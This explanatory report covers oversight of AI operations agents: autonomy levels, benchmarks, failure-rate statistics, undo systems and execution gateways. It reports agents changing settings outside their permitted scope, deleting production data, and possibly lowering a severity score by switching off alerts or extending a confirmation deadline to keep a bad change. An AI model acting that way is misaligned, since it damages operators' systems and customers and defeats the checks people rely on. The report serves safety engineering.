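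*Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends such paired tests, on cases that nobody used to develop the new version. It also recommends comparing the new version's essential abilities with those of a fixed reference version instead of the previous one. Otherwise, ten updates that each lower performance by one percentage point could all pass and together lower it by ten. So far, theory and a simulation support this proposal, but it has not been tested on a real agent.

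Google uses evaluation results to decide how much autonomy an agent gets. Its scale has five levels:

| Level | What the agent does | What people do | What the agent needs to reach this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, though ordinary monitoring raises alerts | Investigate, approve and carry out changes | Nothing |
| L1 | Investigates and suggests causes | Approve and carry out changes | Investigation tools that engineers actually use |
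| L2 | Also carries out changes | Approve every plan | Reliable proposals and a safe way to carry them out |
| L3 | Also approves its own changes in well-defined scenarios | Handle new situations that need several steps | High precision and strong safety controls |
| L4 | Plans several steps, watches the results and adapts until the system is stable | None of these steps | Proven ability to resolve complex incidents from start to finish |

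Agents that change production start at L2. Google promotes them to L3 or L4 only for specific, bounded scenarios, such as routine local capacity shortages and known temporary failures, and only after sustained and statistically significant success on gold data. AI Operator currently works at L3 for minor incidents and at L2 for critical operations. Following the same approach, the shop might let its agent restart servers without approval but keep every deletion and routing edit at L2. An agent that improvised changes B and C without approval would be working at L4.

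The paper doesn't report how often AI Operator chooses the right action or what success rate Google requires for promotion. Its best evidence concerns L1, where a controlled comparison found that giving engineers AI-generated suggestions about the cause of an incident cut the average time to mitigate it by 10 percent. That shows the advice is useful, but it is little evidence of whether the agent can safely act alone.

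### How often agents repair test systems

Public benchmarks publish success rates. One of them, SREGym, contains 90 problems and simulates customer traffic while the agent works. The faults range from wrong settings to failing disks, and some problems combine several faults. The agent first submits a diagnosis, which a language model checks against nine yes-or-no questions. The agent then repairs the system, and programs check whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

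Agents repaired 40.4 to 78.5 percent of the faults, depending on the agent, the model and whether there were background disturbances. The best result for both diagnosing and repairing a fault in the same run was 60.7 percent. The agents did much worse on 13 problems with kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks didn't cover. Without disturbances, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 63.7 percent on problems taken from older benchmarks to 17.9 percent on the new kinds, and Claude Code fell from 60.8 to 28.2 percent.

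Newer models still fail many repair tasks. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 20 such tasks, in 3,000 trials. After an agent says it has finished, the test keeps customer traffic running for three minutes and checks that the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the incident's trigger. It also fails any agent that changed something outside its permitted scope. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 59 percent of its trials on average and about 64 percent at its best setting.

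Some of the failures would be dangerous in production. In 448 failed trials, the agent had changed a setting the task didn't allow it to change. In 38, it had corrected a limit on database connections and then raised it past the safe maximum, much like change A. In 782, the repair was in place when the agent finished but didn't last. A test that checked only the system's settings when the agent finished might have counted these as successes.

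Success also depended heavily on the task. Across all ten models, agents passed 77 percent of trials on one caching fault but only 1 percent on a fault in the component that orders messages. This is a good reason to promote an agent for one kind of incident at a time, as Google does, because an average pass rate of 59 percent is a poor estimate for either task.

Agents do worst when incidents overlap. *SRE-Marathon* keeps about six faults active at once, and no method repaired more than 2.4 percent of them in time. A program with fixed rules and no language model had the highest repair rate. The benchmark is deliberately harsher than a normal hour of operations, since each fault lasts only four to twelve minutes. The agents also used Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna instead of the strongest models.

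Some of this work may not need an improvising agent. In *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis*, Su, Pial and colleagues (2026) collected evidence with an ordinary program and had a model called Jev choose the likely cause from a list. The system got 80 of 105 diagnoses right on 21 SREGym faults, with a median time of 14.6 seconds. It only diagnoses faults, but a team can test it more thoroughly than an improvising agent because the team can list every possible answer beforehand.

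### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent version completes n trials without a harmful action. If its true rate of harmful failures is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05`, so `p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n`

If an agent completes n runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could therefore still be 1 percent. A single failure in those 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent. If each run tested one action, an agent with a 1 percent failure rate that makes 100 changes a day would average one failure a day. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a team would need 30,000 clean runs.

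A team should count harmful actions separately from failed repairs. The shop loses some time when an agent gives up and calls an engineer, but it may lose its accounts if the agent deletes the wrong volume. An agent that repairs only 60 percent of incidents could still be safe to use, provided it does no damage in the other 40 percent.

Running thousands of trials is affordable, but finding that many different incidents would be much harder. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) tested an agent on deliberately created faults. Each run took about five minutes and cost about 50 cents to a dollar. At that rate, 30,000 runs would take 2,500 hours, or about two weeks on eight test systems, and cost $15,000 to $30,000.

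Repeating the same few incidents is a poor substitute for testing new ones, because the repeats aren't independent. In Incident-Arena, GPT-6 Astra had about a 33 percent chance of passing a randomly chosen task five times in a row. Its overall success rate was 59 percent, so that chance would have been only 7 percent if every task had been equally hard. The model tended to pass or fail the same tasks each time, so rerunning a task gave the researchers less information than running a new one.

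*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. In the study, models read web pages about nine chemicals and listed the official hazard warnings, ten times for each chemical. The best model made no mistakes in 90 runs. Treating these runs as independent gave an upper estimate of 3.6 percent for its failure rate. Counting each chemical only once raised that estimate to 33.5 percent. The study used a different method from the 3/n rule, but the rule gives similar figures here, 3.3 percent for 90 runs and 33 percent for nine chemicals.

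### When the real work differs from the trials

The bound applies only to work like the trials. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore divide the work into kinds, estimate a failure rate for each, and weight each rate by that kind's share of the work:

`overall failure rate = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + …`

Here p₁ is the first kind's share of the work and θ₁ is the agent's failure rate on it. Suppose the shop's agent fails in 0.5 percent of restarts and 10 percent of storage changes. If storage changes make up 5 percent of its work, it fails about 1 percent of the time. If their share rises to 30 percent, it fails more than 3 percent of the time, although the agent hasn't changed.

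A team rarely knows these shares exactly, so the study gives them as ranges too. Letting the share of chemicals with a single warning vary from 5 to 35 percent, instead of fixing it at 20, widened the range of failure rates for a system of three models from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. The method also allows for kinds of work that haven't come up yet. For example, if a log of 100 incidents contains no storage problems and the team gives missing evidence a weight of 2, storage problems could still make up about 2 percent of future work (2/102).

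Improvisation is a harder problem because the agent helps decide what kind of work it does. Change B, the deletion of a volume, came up during a repair of failing payments, so a team sorting test incidents by symptom would have filed the incident under payments. Even 300 clean payment incidents would provide almost no evidence about deletions if the quota had never been full in any of them.

The team can add trials for dangers it has thought of. For change B, it could create 100 different test incidents in which the quota is full and one of the unattached volumes belongs to a monthly job. If the agent never deletes that volume, the upper bound on how often it would do so in such incidents is about 3 percent. This test would be useful, but somebody has to think of the monthly job first. Permissions can rule out a whole type of action without anyone having to foresee each danger. If the team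 tests only restarts, it can allow only restarts, so the agent can't delete anything during real work.

### Errors in the measurements

Odmark and colleagues built a test system, agent-breakage, to find out whether an agent does better when it can look up reports of similar past incidents. The system scores each run from 0 to 1, based on whether the agent detects, diagnoses and fixes the fault without causing new problems. During the study, the researchers caught three errors that could each have led them to publish a wrong result.

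The first came from small samples. With three runs per group, the reports seemed to improve the score by 0.17 on a fault involving processor limits. With 20 runs, the improvement fell to 0.09, and with 40 it became a loss of 0.03. Overall, the early estimates overstated the effects about threefold. Scores for the same scenario had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16, so a difference between two groups of three has a standard error of 0.08 to 0.13, close to the size of the effects. Small samples can overstate or understate an effect, but people are more likely to report the large effects. The researchers recommend at least 20 runs per group for each scenario.

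SREGym and Incident-Arena also run each problem only three times with each configuration, so a comparison of two agents on a single problem is weak evidence. Their overall averages are more reliable because they combine many problems.

The second error was selection bias. In operational data, the agent appeared to do 19 percent better when it found relevant reports. But it found them mostly for incidents like those it had already handled, which were easier for it. When the researchers switched the reports on and off for the same faults, the improvement shrank to 3.9 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. A canary test of an agent has the same weakness if the new version gets only minor incidents while the old version or the engineers get the rest. Assigning incidents of the same kind at random would avoid this bias.

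The third was a bug in the test system. Its search index sometimes returned at most three reports when dozens should have matched. The researchers noticed the bug because supposedly identical runs gave different results.

They also exclude runs in which the test system failed before the agent could act properly, so that the agent isn't blamed for a broken test. This is sensible when measuring skill, but it can hide safety failures. If an agent's own command disables the monitoring, a careless team might discard the run as a technical fault and lose its most important result.

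Counting the best of several attempts can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. *When Agents Fail* (2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 45 coding tasks. For one combination of model and coding tool, the share of tasks solved at least once was 19.4 percentage points higher than the average success rate. The average is the right figure for live systems, where an agent can't repeat an action such as deleting a volume and keep only the best result.

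### The same mistake everywhere

Testing one version of the agent thoroughly and then using it everywhere creates a new risk, because one flaw can affect every service at once. Suppose 50 services use the same agent, an outage at their cloud provider hits them all, and the agent has a 1 percent chance of making a harmful change in each service. The average number of harmful changes is 0.5 whether or not the mistakes are independent. If they are independent, there is a 91 percent chance that at most one service is harmed. If they all come from the same flaw in the model, there is a 1 percent chance that all 50 are harmed together.

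The benchmarks suggest that agents share blind spots. In one SREGym problem, the disk occasionally fails to return data. Both Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling, and neither suggested checking the disk in any run. Using models from different companies may not solve this. On the message-ordering fault in Incident-Arena, models from five companies together passed 2 of 150 trials.

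Having several models vote helps only with mistakes they don't share. In the chemical study, a vote among three models corrected 36 of the 37 errors that individual models made. It missed one when one model's service was unavailable and the other two disagreed. But the best model made no errors by itself, and the upper estimate of its error rate was 3.6 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for the vote. If whatever makes the best model fail also makes the others fail, the vote can't be more reliable than that model.

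A company can limit shared mistakes by introducing a new agent version to a few services at a time and keeping the old version on some of them. This works for flaws that appear in everyday incidents. A flaw that appears only during a provider-wide outage could go unnoticed through the whole rollout, as did the faulty code that Google released region by region before its June 2025 outage. For widespread emergencies, Google's engineers have a "Red Button" that can pause every agent's actions or withdraw L3 autonomy everywhere at once.

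## From rollback plans to undo recorded during the work

Google's "Red Button" stops an agent from making further changes, but it leaves the earlier ones in place. Engineers reverse a release by following a rollback plan, a set of steps they wrote beforehand. An agent that improvises its changes has no such plan, so researchers have tried to make each change reversible by saving the old state just before it.

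### What a rollback plan relies on

A rollback plan works because a release replaces one known version with another. The old package is still in storage, and it was running in production until the release began. The team can also practice the rollback on a test fleet, as Amazon's engineers do. During an outage, nobody has to work out what the old system looked like or how to restore it.

An improvised repair has no named earlier version to return to and no tested way to undo it. Suppose the shop's agent makes five changes in twenty minutes: it raises a timeout, lowers a cache limit, edits the routing rule, turns off a health check and moves a scheduled job to another server. If payments get worse, the engineer who takes over needs the five old settings, and any that were set by hand won't be in the repository.

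Reversing only some of the changes is riskier still. Each of the five changes can be in place or undone, which gives 32 combinations, and the system has run in only six of them. If the engineer reverses the third change and keeps the other four, the shop will run on a combination that nobody has tried.

A separate program that saves the old state automatically is more reliable than having the agent note the old value and the reverse command before each step, because it doesn't depend on the agent's understanding. An agent that misunderstands a command will probably misunderstand how to reverse it too. At DataTalks.Club, the agent would have had to know that `terraform destroy` now covered the live database to record a correct undo step.

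### Good changes made in the meantime

Planned releases also become harder to roll back as teams release more often. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe what Google calls the Intervening Pull Request Problem, in which returning to the last version known to work removes everything added since, including any bug fixes and security patches. If a team releases 20 changes evenly over a day and finds a fault in one of them six hours after its release, a rollback also removes about five later changes. At 80 changes a day, it removes about 20 later changes.

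Google's engineers recommend two ways around this. One is the feature flag, a setting that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release. It helps only if somebody added it before the fault appeared. The other is to "fix forward" by having an AI system write and deploy a patch for the fault while everything else stays in place. The patch is new code written during an incident, so it needs the same review and testing as any other improvised change. The paper says Google must adopt both practices but gives no results for either.

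One-off changes have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent saves the text of the shop's routing rule at 14:00 and then makes change C, the edit that steers customers away from faulty servers. At 14:10 an engineer adds a line that blocks an attacker. At 14:15 the agent restores the saved text, which removes the engineer's line and lets the attacker reach the shop again.

### Rewind, repair and replay

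*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes a system built for people who run email servers. It could return to an earlier state without losing what had happened since. An operator might, for example, install a faulty spam filter and lose incoming messages for hours. Restoring a backup would remove the filter, but also every message that had arrived since the backup.

Their system first rewinds everything on disk, including the operating system and mailboxes, to a time before the mistake. The operator then repairs the server however seems best. Finally, the system replays what users and senders did in the meantime, so the lost messages arrive again and pass through the corrected filter. Slides in USENIX's *Undo for Sysadmin* point out that checkpoints, the saved records of a system's state, provide only the rewind.

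To make the replay possible, a program between the users and the mail server records each request before the server handles it. It records what the user wanted, such as deleting a particular message, rather than what the server did, because the server may have handled the request wrongly. Copying the old results forward would then overwrite the repair with the same errors.

Replay can contradict what users have already seen, such as when the corrected filter removes a message that a user has read. The system compares the replay's output with the original and leaves an explanation in the mailbox if a message has changed or disappeared. It can also cancel a later deletion that the user may have based on the old version.

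Some effects can't be taken back. The system won't deliver a message during a replay once the sender knows it has failed, because the sender may have phoned the recipient instead. To leave time for repairs, the system typically holds the final failure notice for four hours, but it immediately sends a provisional notice saying that delivery failed and the server will keep trying.

Brown and Patterson tested the system with 10,000 simulated users. A 120 GB disk could hold about three weeks of requests. Rewinding took almost ten minutes because of a workaround in the prototype, although the storage system could restore a saved state in about eight seconds. Replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the requests had originally arrived, so half an hour of peak traffic took about 23 minutes to replay, and a full day of it would take more than 18 hours. The tests didn't examine whether operators made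 better repairs with the system.

This design suits improvised repairs because it doesn't restrict the repair or require anyone to predict the mistake. However, Brown and Patterson had to define 13 kinds of email request in advance, and their system has to be running before the mistake happens. During an undo, users could read their mail but not change it, and new messages had to wait. A shop with the same restrictions couldn't take orders during an undo. If its agent had corrupted the order records for 30 minutes, the replay would also have to resubmit 600 orders without charging the customers again.

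### Undo steps that Stratus records

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) makes undo part of the agent's own work. The Stratus system, also tested in the SREGym benchmark, uses four agents: one to detect the failure, one to diagnose it, one to repair it and one to undo failed repairs. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access.

Stratus judges a repair by a severity score, which the paper defines as a weighted sum:

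`μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|`

Here, s is the state of the system, |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of violated service agreements (promises about speed, availability and the like), and |L| is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ can be any positive numbers. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

Whether a repair counts as a success can depend on the weights. Suppose three alerts are active, and a repair clears two of them but disables one machine. If every weight is 1, severity falls from 3 to 2. If a lost machine instead has a weight of 3, severity rises from 3 to 4.

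Stratus treats each repair as a transaction. It records the starting state, runs up to 20 commands and measures severity again. If the system is still running and severity is no higher than at the start, the repair commits. Otherwise the undo agent restores the starting state. Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with examples like these:

| Repair | Severity before, during and after | Result |
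|---|---|---|
| Move work off a faulty machine | 12, 18, 9 | Commits at 9 |
| Upgrade a program | 15, 22, 11 | Commits at 11 |
| Install a faulty version | 15, 24, 30 | Undo returns it to 15 |

The rule lets severity rise temporarily, because some good repairs make matters worse before they improve them. The intermediate values that the paper calls "hidden" are hidden only from the other agents, and customers are using the live system throughout. If a five-minute transaction makes every payment fail, the shop loses 100 orders even if Stratus then restores the old settings perfectly. Rehearsing the repair on a branch would have prevented those failed payments.

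Stratus saves the old state of each object the agent changes so that the changes can be undone. It keeps these records on a stack, a list whose newest entry always comes off first. The order matters when the agent edits the same object twice. If the agent raises a limit from 10 to 20 and then to 50, the stack holds 10 and 20, and the undo agent restores 20 and then 10. In the opposite order, the limit would end at 20, with the first edit still in place.

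Kubernetes, the system that Stratus repairs, makes undoing changes fairly easy. Users describe the state they want and the software tries to reach it, so restoring the old description is often enough. The undo agent works through the stack and makes no choices of its own. The researchers are considering letting a language model choose which changes to undo, which would make undo more flexible but add another improvised decision.

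Stratus rejects commands it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

### The proof and its assumptions

Chen and colleagues prove that Stratus never leaves severity above its starting level, assuming that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly.

Suppose severity is 15 when Stratus detects the failure. Reading logs doesn't change it. The first repair either commits with severity at 15 or lower, or it fails and undo returns severity to 15. The next repair starts from the level the first one left and can't end above it, so severity can't be above 15 at the end of any repair, however many the agent tries.

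The third assumption, the 20-command limit, isn't needed for this result, but it restricts how long the system can stay in a worse condition during a repair. The researchers chose the limit by testing how many steps agents needed. With GPT-4o, Stratus solved no problems when limited to three steps and about 54 percent when limited to ten, and agents gained little beyond 15. The limit is therefore based on how many steps a repair takes rather than how much harm those steps can do, even though a single command can delete a volume.

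The proof also assumes that only agents change the system. On a live service, an unrelated machine may fail during a good repair and raise severity, so Stratus would undo the repair. Stratus may also commit a useless repair because something else improved, as can happen in any comparison without a control.

### How much undo helped

The researchers tested Stratus on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab, using GPT-4o. They then removed undo, and finally removed retries as well:

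| Version of Stratus | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Retries, with undo before each new attempt | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, even though it took the longest. This suggests that the full version, with both retries and undo, did better because each attempt started from a clean state, not because it had more time. An agent that retries without undo has to repair both the original fault and the damage from its earlier attempts.

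An agent that retries also needs a good way to tell when the work is finished. Stratus checks whether the alerts have cleared, whether test requests succeed and whether the components are healthy. In one problem, every component looked healthy after the first repair, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. Stratus kept looking, found that a service was running the wrong program and corrected it. All 120 requests in the next test succeeded.

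The test used only thirteen problems, so the success rates are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 42 to 87 percent for the full version and about 8 to 50 percent for retries without undo. The result also depended on the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. The full version solved 69.2 percent of the problems at a temperature of zero, but between 33 and 56 percent at four higher settings.

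GPT-4o is also an old model, and the researchers used its August 2024 version. Newer models should need fewer attempts, so undo would raise their success rate less. But GPT-6 Astra's 59 percent pass rate on Incident-Arena suggests that they still fail often enough to need it. Undo also doesn't make up for a weak model. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, the full version of Stratus solved only three of the 13 problems.

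Results were less favourable on a second benchmark, ITBench. Stratus solved 9 of the 18 repair problems, the same number as without undo. It solved eight problems by restarting the failing components, which leaves little for undo to reverse. The restarts worked because the benchmark's artificial faults disappeared afterwards, and the researchers acknowledge that this may not happen with real faults such as a wrong setting or broken hardware.

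ITBench evaluates a repair mainly by whether alerts are absent soon afterwards. Chen and colleagues warn that this could miss harmful side effects that don't raise an alert immediately. Stratus's own commit rule can miss them for the same reason.

### Change B commits

Suppose the shop uses this rule for change B, the deletion of a volume that looks unused, and sets every weight to 1. Three alerts are active before the deletion, for failing payments, slow responses and the full storage quota. The failing payments also violate one service agreement, so severity is 4. The agent deletes the volume, which clears the quota alert and lowers severity to 3, so the deletion commits.

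At the end of the month, the accounting job fails because the volume is missing. Severity rises again, but the transaction ended weeks earlier. The rule compares the system immediately before and after a repair, so it can't detect harm that appears later. The deletion would have committed even without a quota alert, because the rule also accepts a repair that leaves severity unchanged.

In practice, Stratus would probably refuse to delete the volume or would move its contents elsewhere first. But a full copy needs as much storage as the original, and the account has already reached its quota. Keeping the copy there would use up the space the agent was trying to free. The shop could pay for storage in a second account, which would make the deletion reversible. Someone would then have to decide how long to keep the copy, because the commit rule doesn't include a retention period.

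The severity score can also miss immediate harm, because it counts problems without measuring their size. Suppose 10 percent of payments are failing, and a mistake in change C raises that to 60 percent. The same alert may stay active and the same agreement is still violated, so the score may not change. An agent could also lower the score by switching off an alert. The shop should also compare the share of payments that fail, and prevent the agent from editing its own alerts.

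### When undo can't restore the old state

Exact undo is easiest for settings. Chen and colleagues concede that it is harder for an application's own data and for effects on outside systems. Suppose an agent gives a cleanup program the wrong settings, and the program deletes 5,000 customer records before the transaction ends. Stratus can restore the settings, but doing so doesn't bring back the records.

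Undo also has to work when the system is at its worst. If change C cuts off the agent's own connection, the undo agent may have the old rule but no way to apply it. The shop could instead have the router apply the new rule for five minutes and then restore the old one unless the agent confirmed the change. An agent that had locked itself out couldn't confirm, so the router would restore the old rule automatically.

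The single-writer assumption covers only Stratus's own agents. On most live systems, engineers, release pipelines and programs that add servers when traffic rises also make changes. If one of them edits an object during the agent's transaction, restoring the saved version erases that edit. A 20-command repair can therefore have the same problem as a rollback that covers a whole day. The paper lists the lack of protection against simultaneous changes as a limitation.

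### Watching after each change

A controller can also check for harm after each change an agent makes instead of at the end of a repair. Odmark and colleagues include one in agent-breakage, their test system for Kubernetes agents. Before the agent makes a change that needs no human approval, the controller saves the current state. After the change, it watches the metrics the service has targets for, such as its error rate, for several seconds. If they worsen, it restores the saved state and sends the agent the reason.

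The controller can limit the damage better than a single check after 20 commands, because it has only one recent change to reverse. But it may block repairs that have to make things worse first. In the example of moving work off a faulty machine, severity rises from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9. If the targets worsened after the first command, the controller would reverse it, so the agent could never finish the repair.

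Watching for only a few seconds also misses many faults. At 20 orders a minute, a 30-second watch would cover about ten orders. If a change makes 10 percent of payments fail, there is a 35 percent chance that all ten succeed. The controller would catch this fault more often on a busier service, but it would still miss the accounting job.

After two automatic reversals in the same incident, the controller pauses the third attempt until a person has reviewed it. Stratus allows up to nine retries. More attempts give an agent more chances to find a good repair, but they also make it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. If each bad repair has a 5 percent chance of passing the checks, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent for ten independent bad repairs and 10 percent for two. A low limit also brings in a person when the agent has probably misunderstood the fault.

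The controller handles one object at a time and covers only program deployments, configuration and stored secrets. Larger changes need approval, which was simulated by a program in the tests. Odmark and colleagues used the controller in their experiments but didn't measure how much it helped, so it illustrates the design more than it shows that the design works.

### How long the old version lasts

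Harm that appears after a month can be undone only if the old data still exist. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a command line for language models that keeps changes reversible for as long as possible. A user describes a task in plain language, and a model writes the code for it.

NaSh changes the real files immediately and keeps their old versions in a separate layer for each task. BranchFS instead leaves the real files unchanged and puts the new versions in a branch. With NaSh, other programs can use the new files straight away, and the user can still undo the whole task much later or restore only some of the files.

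The old versions take up disk space. Gyawali and colleagues compare committing a task to emptying a recycle bin, because both free space but make it impossible to undo. NaSh could commit the oldest tasks automatically when the disk gets too full. This would create an undo deadline, after which the old state is no longer available.

That deadline depends on how much work the agent does afterward, regardless of the likely harm. If the shop's agent replaces or deletes 20 GB of data a day and the undo disk holds 400 GB, each old version lasts about 20 days. If the agent replaces or deletes twice as much, each version lasts about ten days. The accounting job runs once a month, so the old version of its data could disappear before anyone notices the mistake.

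A fixed delay is more predictable but can also be too short. If the shop had Railway's 48-hour delay and deleted the volume on a random day of a 30-day month, the accounting job would have only about a 7 percent chance of running before the delay ended. The delay would have to be longer than a month to cover that job. Storing every temporary file that long would be expensive, so teams should set longer delays for data that they can't recreate.

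Waiting longer also gives other work more time to build on the change. Gyawali and colleagues suggest giving each file a version number, so that NaSh can warn the user if another task has since edited the file. This would have protected the engineer's line in the shop's routing rule. Like a merge, though, it can miss conflicts between separate files. If one task installs a package and a later task installs another that depends on it, undoing only the first task breaks the second package.

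NaSh is still a design, and it covers files on a single computer. It would block calls to outside services unless the user allowed them, because such calls are hard to undo.

### What the agent remembers after an undo

After an undo, the agent's notes may no longer match the system. If it remembers raising a limit from 10 to 20 and the undo restores the limit to 10, it may base its next repair on the wrong number. But if its memory is erased along with the change, it might try the same failed repair again. Stratus keeps a record of what went wrong in earlier attempts and can drop misleading thoughts from those attempts.

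In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the error was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Most of the tasks involved answering research questions rather than repairing infrastructure, and a language model classified the errors, so the proportions may not apply to repair agents. The results still suggest that an agent needs new information after an undo, such as the reason the repair failed.

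*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next, describes rollback as the rarest capability. The field has concentrated on helping agents store and retrieve information. The survey covers agents' memories, permissions and unfinished tasks, so it doesn't show how many infrastructure tools lack undo. But a repair agent with long-term memory could carry a wrong belief into the next incident even after its changes to the infrastructure have been reversed.

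### Compensation

When restoring a saved state can't reverse an action, a team may be able to use compensation, a new action that offsets the old one. Suppose a mistake in change C sends some payment requests twice and charges 100 customers double. Restoring the old rule prevents more double charges, but the shop still has to refund the 100 customers. The refunds may take several days and don't undo any overdraft fees customers paid in the meantime.

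A compensating action, such as a refund, also needs protection against repeats. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent restored from a checkpoint may repeat an action that has already taken effect, including a payment. Ordinary software avoids this by giving each request a key, so that the payment provider ignores a second request with the same key. But if a program calculates the key from the request's wording, and the agent words the request differently the second time, the key changes and the customer gets two refunds. It would be safer to build the key from the order number and the type of action, which stay the same.

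A team can prepare compensation without knowing what the agent will do in a particular incident, because it only needs to decide once, for each tool, how to offset that tool's effects. A refund offsets a card charge, for example, and a correction offsets an incorrect message. An agent may combine its tools in thousands of ways, but the number of tools can be small. SRE-Marathon, for example, provides only 19. When a repair fails, a program can look up the prepared action for each step the agent took and run these actions in reverse order. If one of these actions fails, the program should stop and show an engineer which effects remain.

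This preparation also shows which tools have no adequate compensation. PocketOS could rebuild some of its lost bookings because other records happened to contain the same facts. The shop may have no other record of the data on its accounting volume. In that case, the agent shouldn't be able to delete the volume without a backup, however much that would lower the severity score.

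## Limits enforced where commands are executed

A ban on deleting a volume that has no backup works only if the agent can't get around it, so the system that carries out the command should check for the backup. Nobody needs to know the agent's plan, because the limit applies equally to planned commands, improvised ones and typing mistakes. Operators were using such limits long before AI agents.

### A minimum number of servers

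On 28 February 2017, engineers at AWS were looking into a slow billing system for S3, the company's file storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), one of them followed an established playbook and at 9:37 ran a command to remove a few servers. One input was wrong, and the command removed more servers than intended. Those servers supported the index of every object stored in the region and the system that allocates space for new ones. Both had to restart completely, which AWS hadn't done in its larger regions for many years. S3 returned to normal at 13:54.

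The engineer was authorized to run the command, and the playbook was sound. AWS then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity.

If a subsystem has 100 servers and needs 70, the minimum blocks the 31st removal, whatever the reason for it. If the tool removes one server a minute, engineers also have half an hour to notice the mistake before the tool reaches the minimum. Whoever sets the minimum has to know how much capacity the subsystem needs, but doesn't have to foresee a typing error or an agent's reasoning.

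For two hours, AWS also couldn't update the individual entries on its public status page, because the page's administration console depended on S3. A stop control for agents has the same weakness if it runs on the infrastructure the agents are changing.

### Changes that expire unless someone confirms them

Network engineers often configure a router through the network it controls, so a mistake can lock them out. On Juniper's routers, the `commit confirmed` command applies a new configuration temporarily. According to Juniper, if nobody confirms it within ten minutes, the router restores the earlier configuration and the engineer's access. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes how a program can do the same and choose a different deadline. The router also restores the earlier configuration if another program ends the session before the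 confirmation arrives.

In the NANOG mailing-list thread *junos config commit question*, a network engineer describes using this command with a five-minute deadline and an egg timer set for three minutes. The engineer then presses enter a few times to check that the connection still works, and confirms the change. Without the timer, the engineer forgets to confirm and the router undoes a good change.

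An agent is unlikely to forget to confirm a change, but it may confirm too readily. If it confirms as soon as the command succeeds, the deadline protects only against changes that lock the agent out. Juniper lets a program extend the deadline any number of times, so an agent could keep a bad change in place indefinitely without confirming it. It would be safer to have a separate program confirm the change after checking its effect on customers, and to give the agent no permission to confirm changes or extend the deadline.

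### Google's execution gateway

Google enforces limits on its agents through an execution gateway, a service between an agent and production that checks each requested action by fixed rules before carrying it out. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it Actus or the Actuation Agent. AI Operator can't run a script on production directly. Its request goes through these steps:

1. Actus gives the agent a catalogue of the tools it may currently use, such as draining traffic or adding capacity.
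2. The agent submits an `EvaluateAction` request. Actus fills in the necessary parameters and turns the request into an exact plan.
3. Actus performs a dry run, checks that the action addresses an open incident, and looks for other actions already under way.
4. If the agent asked to act without approval but the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, Actus lowers the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer.
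5. After the action starts, Actus keeps checking the infrastructure to find out whether it succeeded.

Actus also provides the "Red Button", which can block new actions as well as pause those in progress.

The agent can investigate freely and choose among the remedies, but Actus controls how each one is carried out. Google also requires that no tool behind the gateway be able to take down production by itself. Before a drain, for example, the system checks that there is enough capacity and applies a global rate limit, whether the request came from an agent or a person. AWS's minimum for S3 works the same way.

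Whether the open-incident check blocks a change depends on how strictly Google defines it. When the shop's agent reaches change B, the deletion of a volume, an incident about failing payments is open. A loose check would allow the deletion, while a stricter one would require evidence that the volume is related to payments.

Google's published results give little evidence of how well the gateway works. The paper doesn't report how many requests Actus refused or passed to an engineer, how often it delayed a good repair, or whether any action it allowed did harm. Google's AI-generated investigation dashboards cut the average time to mitigate the incidents they support by about 44 percent, but the dashboards only help people investigate.

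A gateway protects production only if the agent has no other way in. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a Kubernetes design in which agents have no network route to the cluster's control interface and can reach nothing on the internet except the model they use. In production, agents can read freely but need approval for changes, and the system refuses all deletions. It hands the incident to a person after repeated failed repairs or refused requests.

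In this design, each approval covers one tool with exact arguments and then expires, so the agent can't reuse it for something else. This alone wouldn't have protected DataTalks.Club, where the `terraform destroy` command stayed the same but a new state file changed what it would delete. The approval would also need to become invalid if the dry run's result changed.

### Limits that could have stopped the PocketOS loss

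PocketOS had no such gateway between its agent and Railway, its hosting company. Five common limits would have affected the deletion of its production volume differently:

| Limit | Effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Separate agent identity, with access only on demand | The agent finds no permanent token to use |
| Token that can only manage domains | Railway rejects the deletion request |
| Rate limit | None, because the agent sent a single request |
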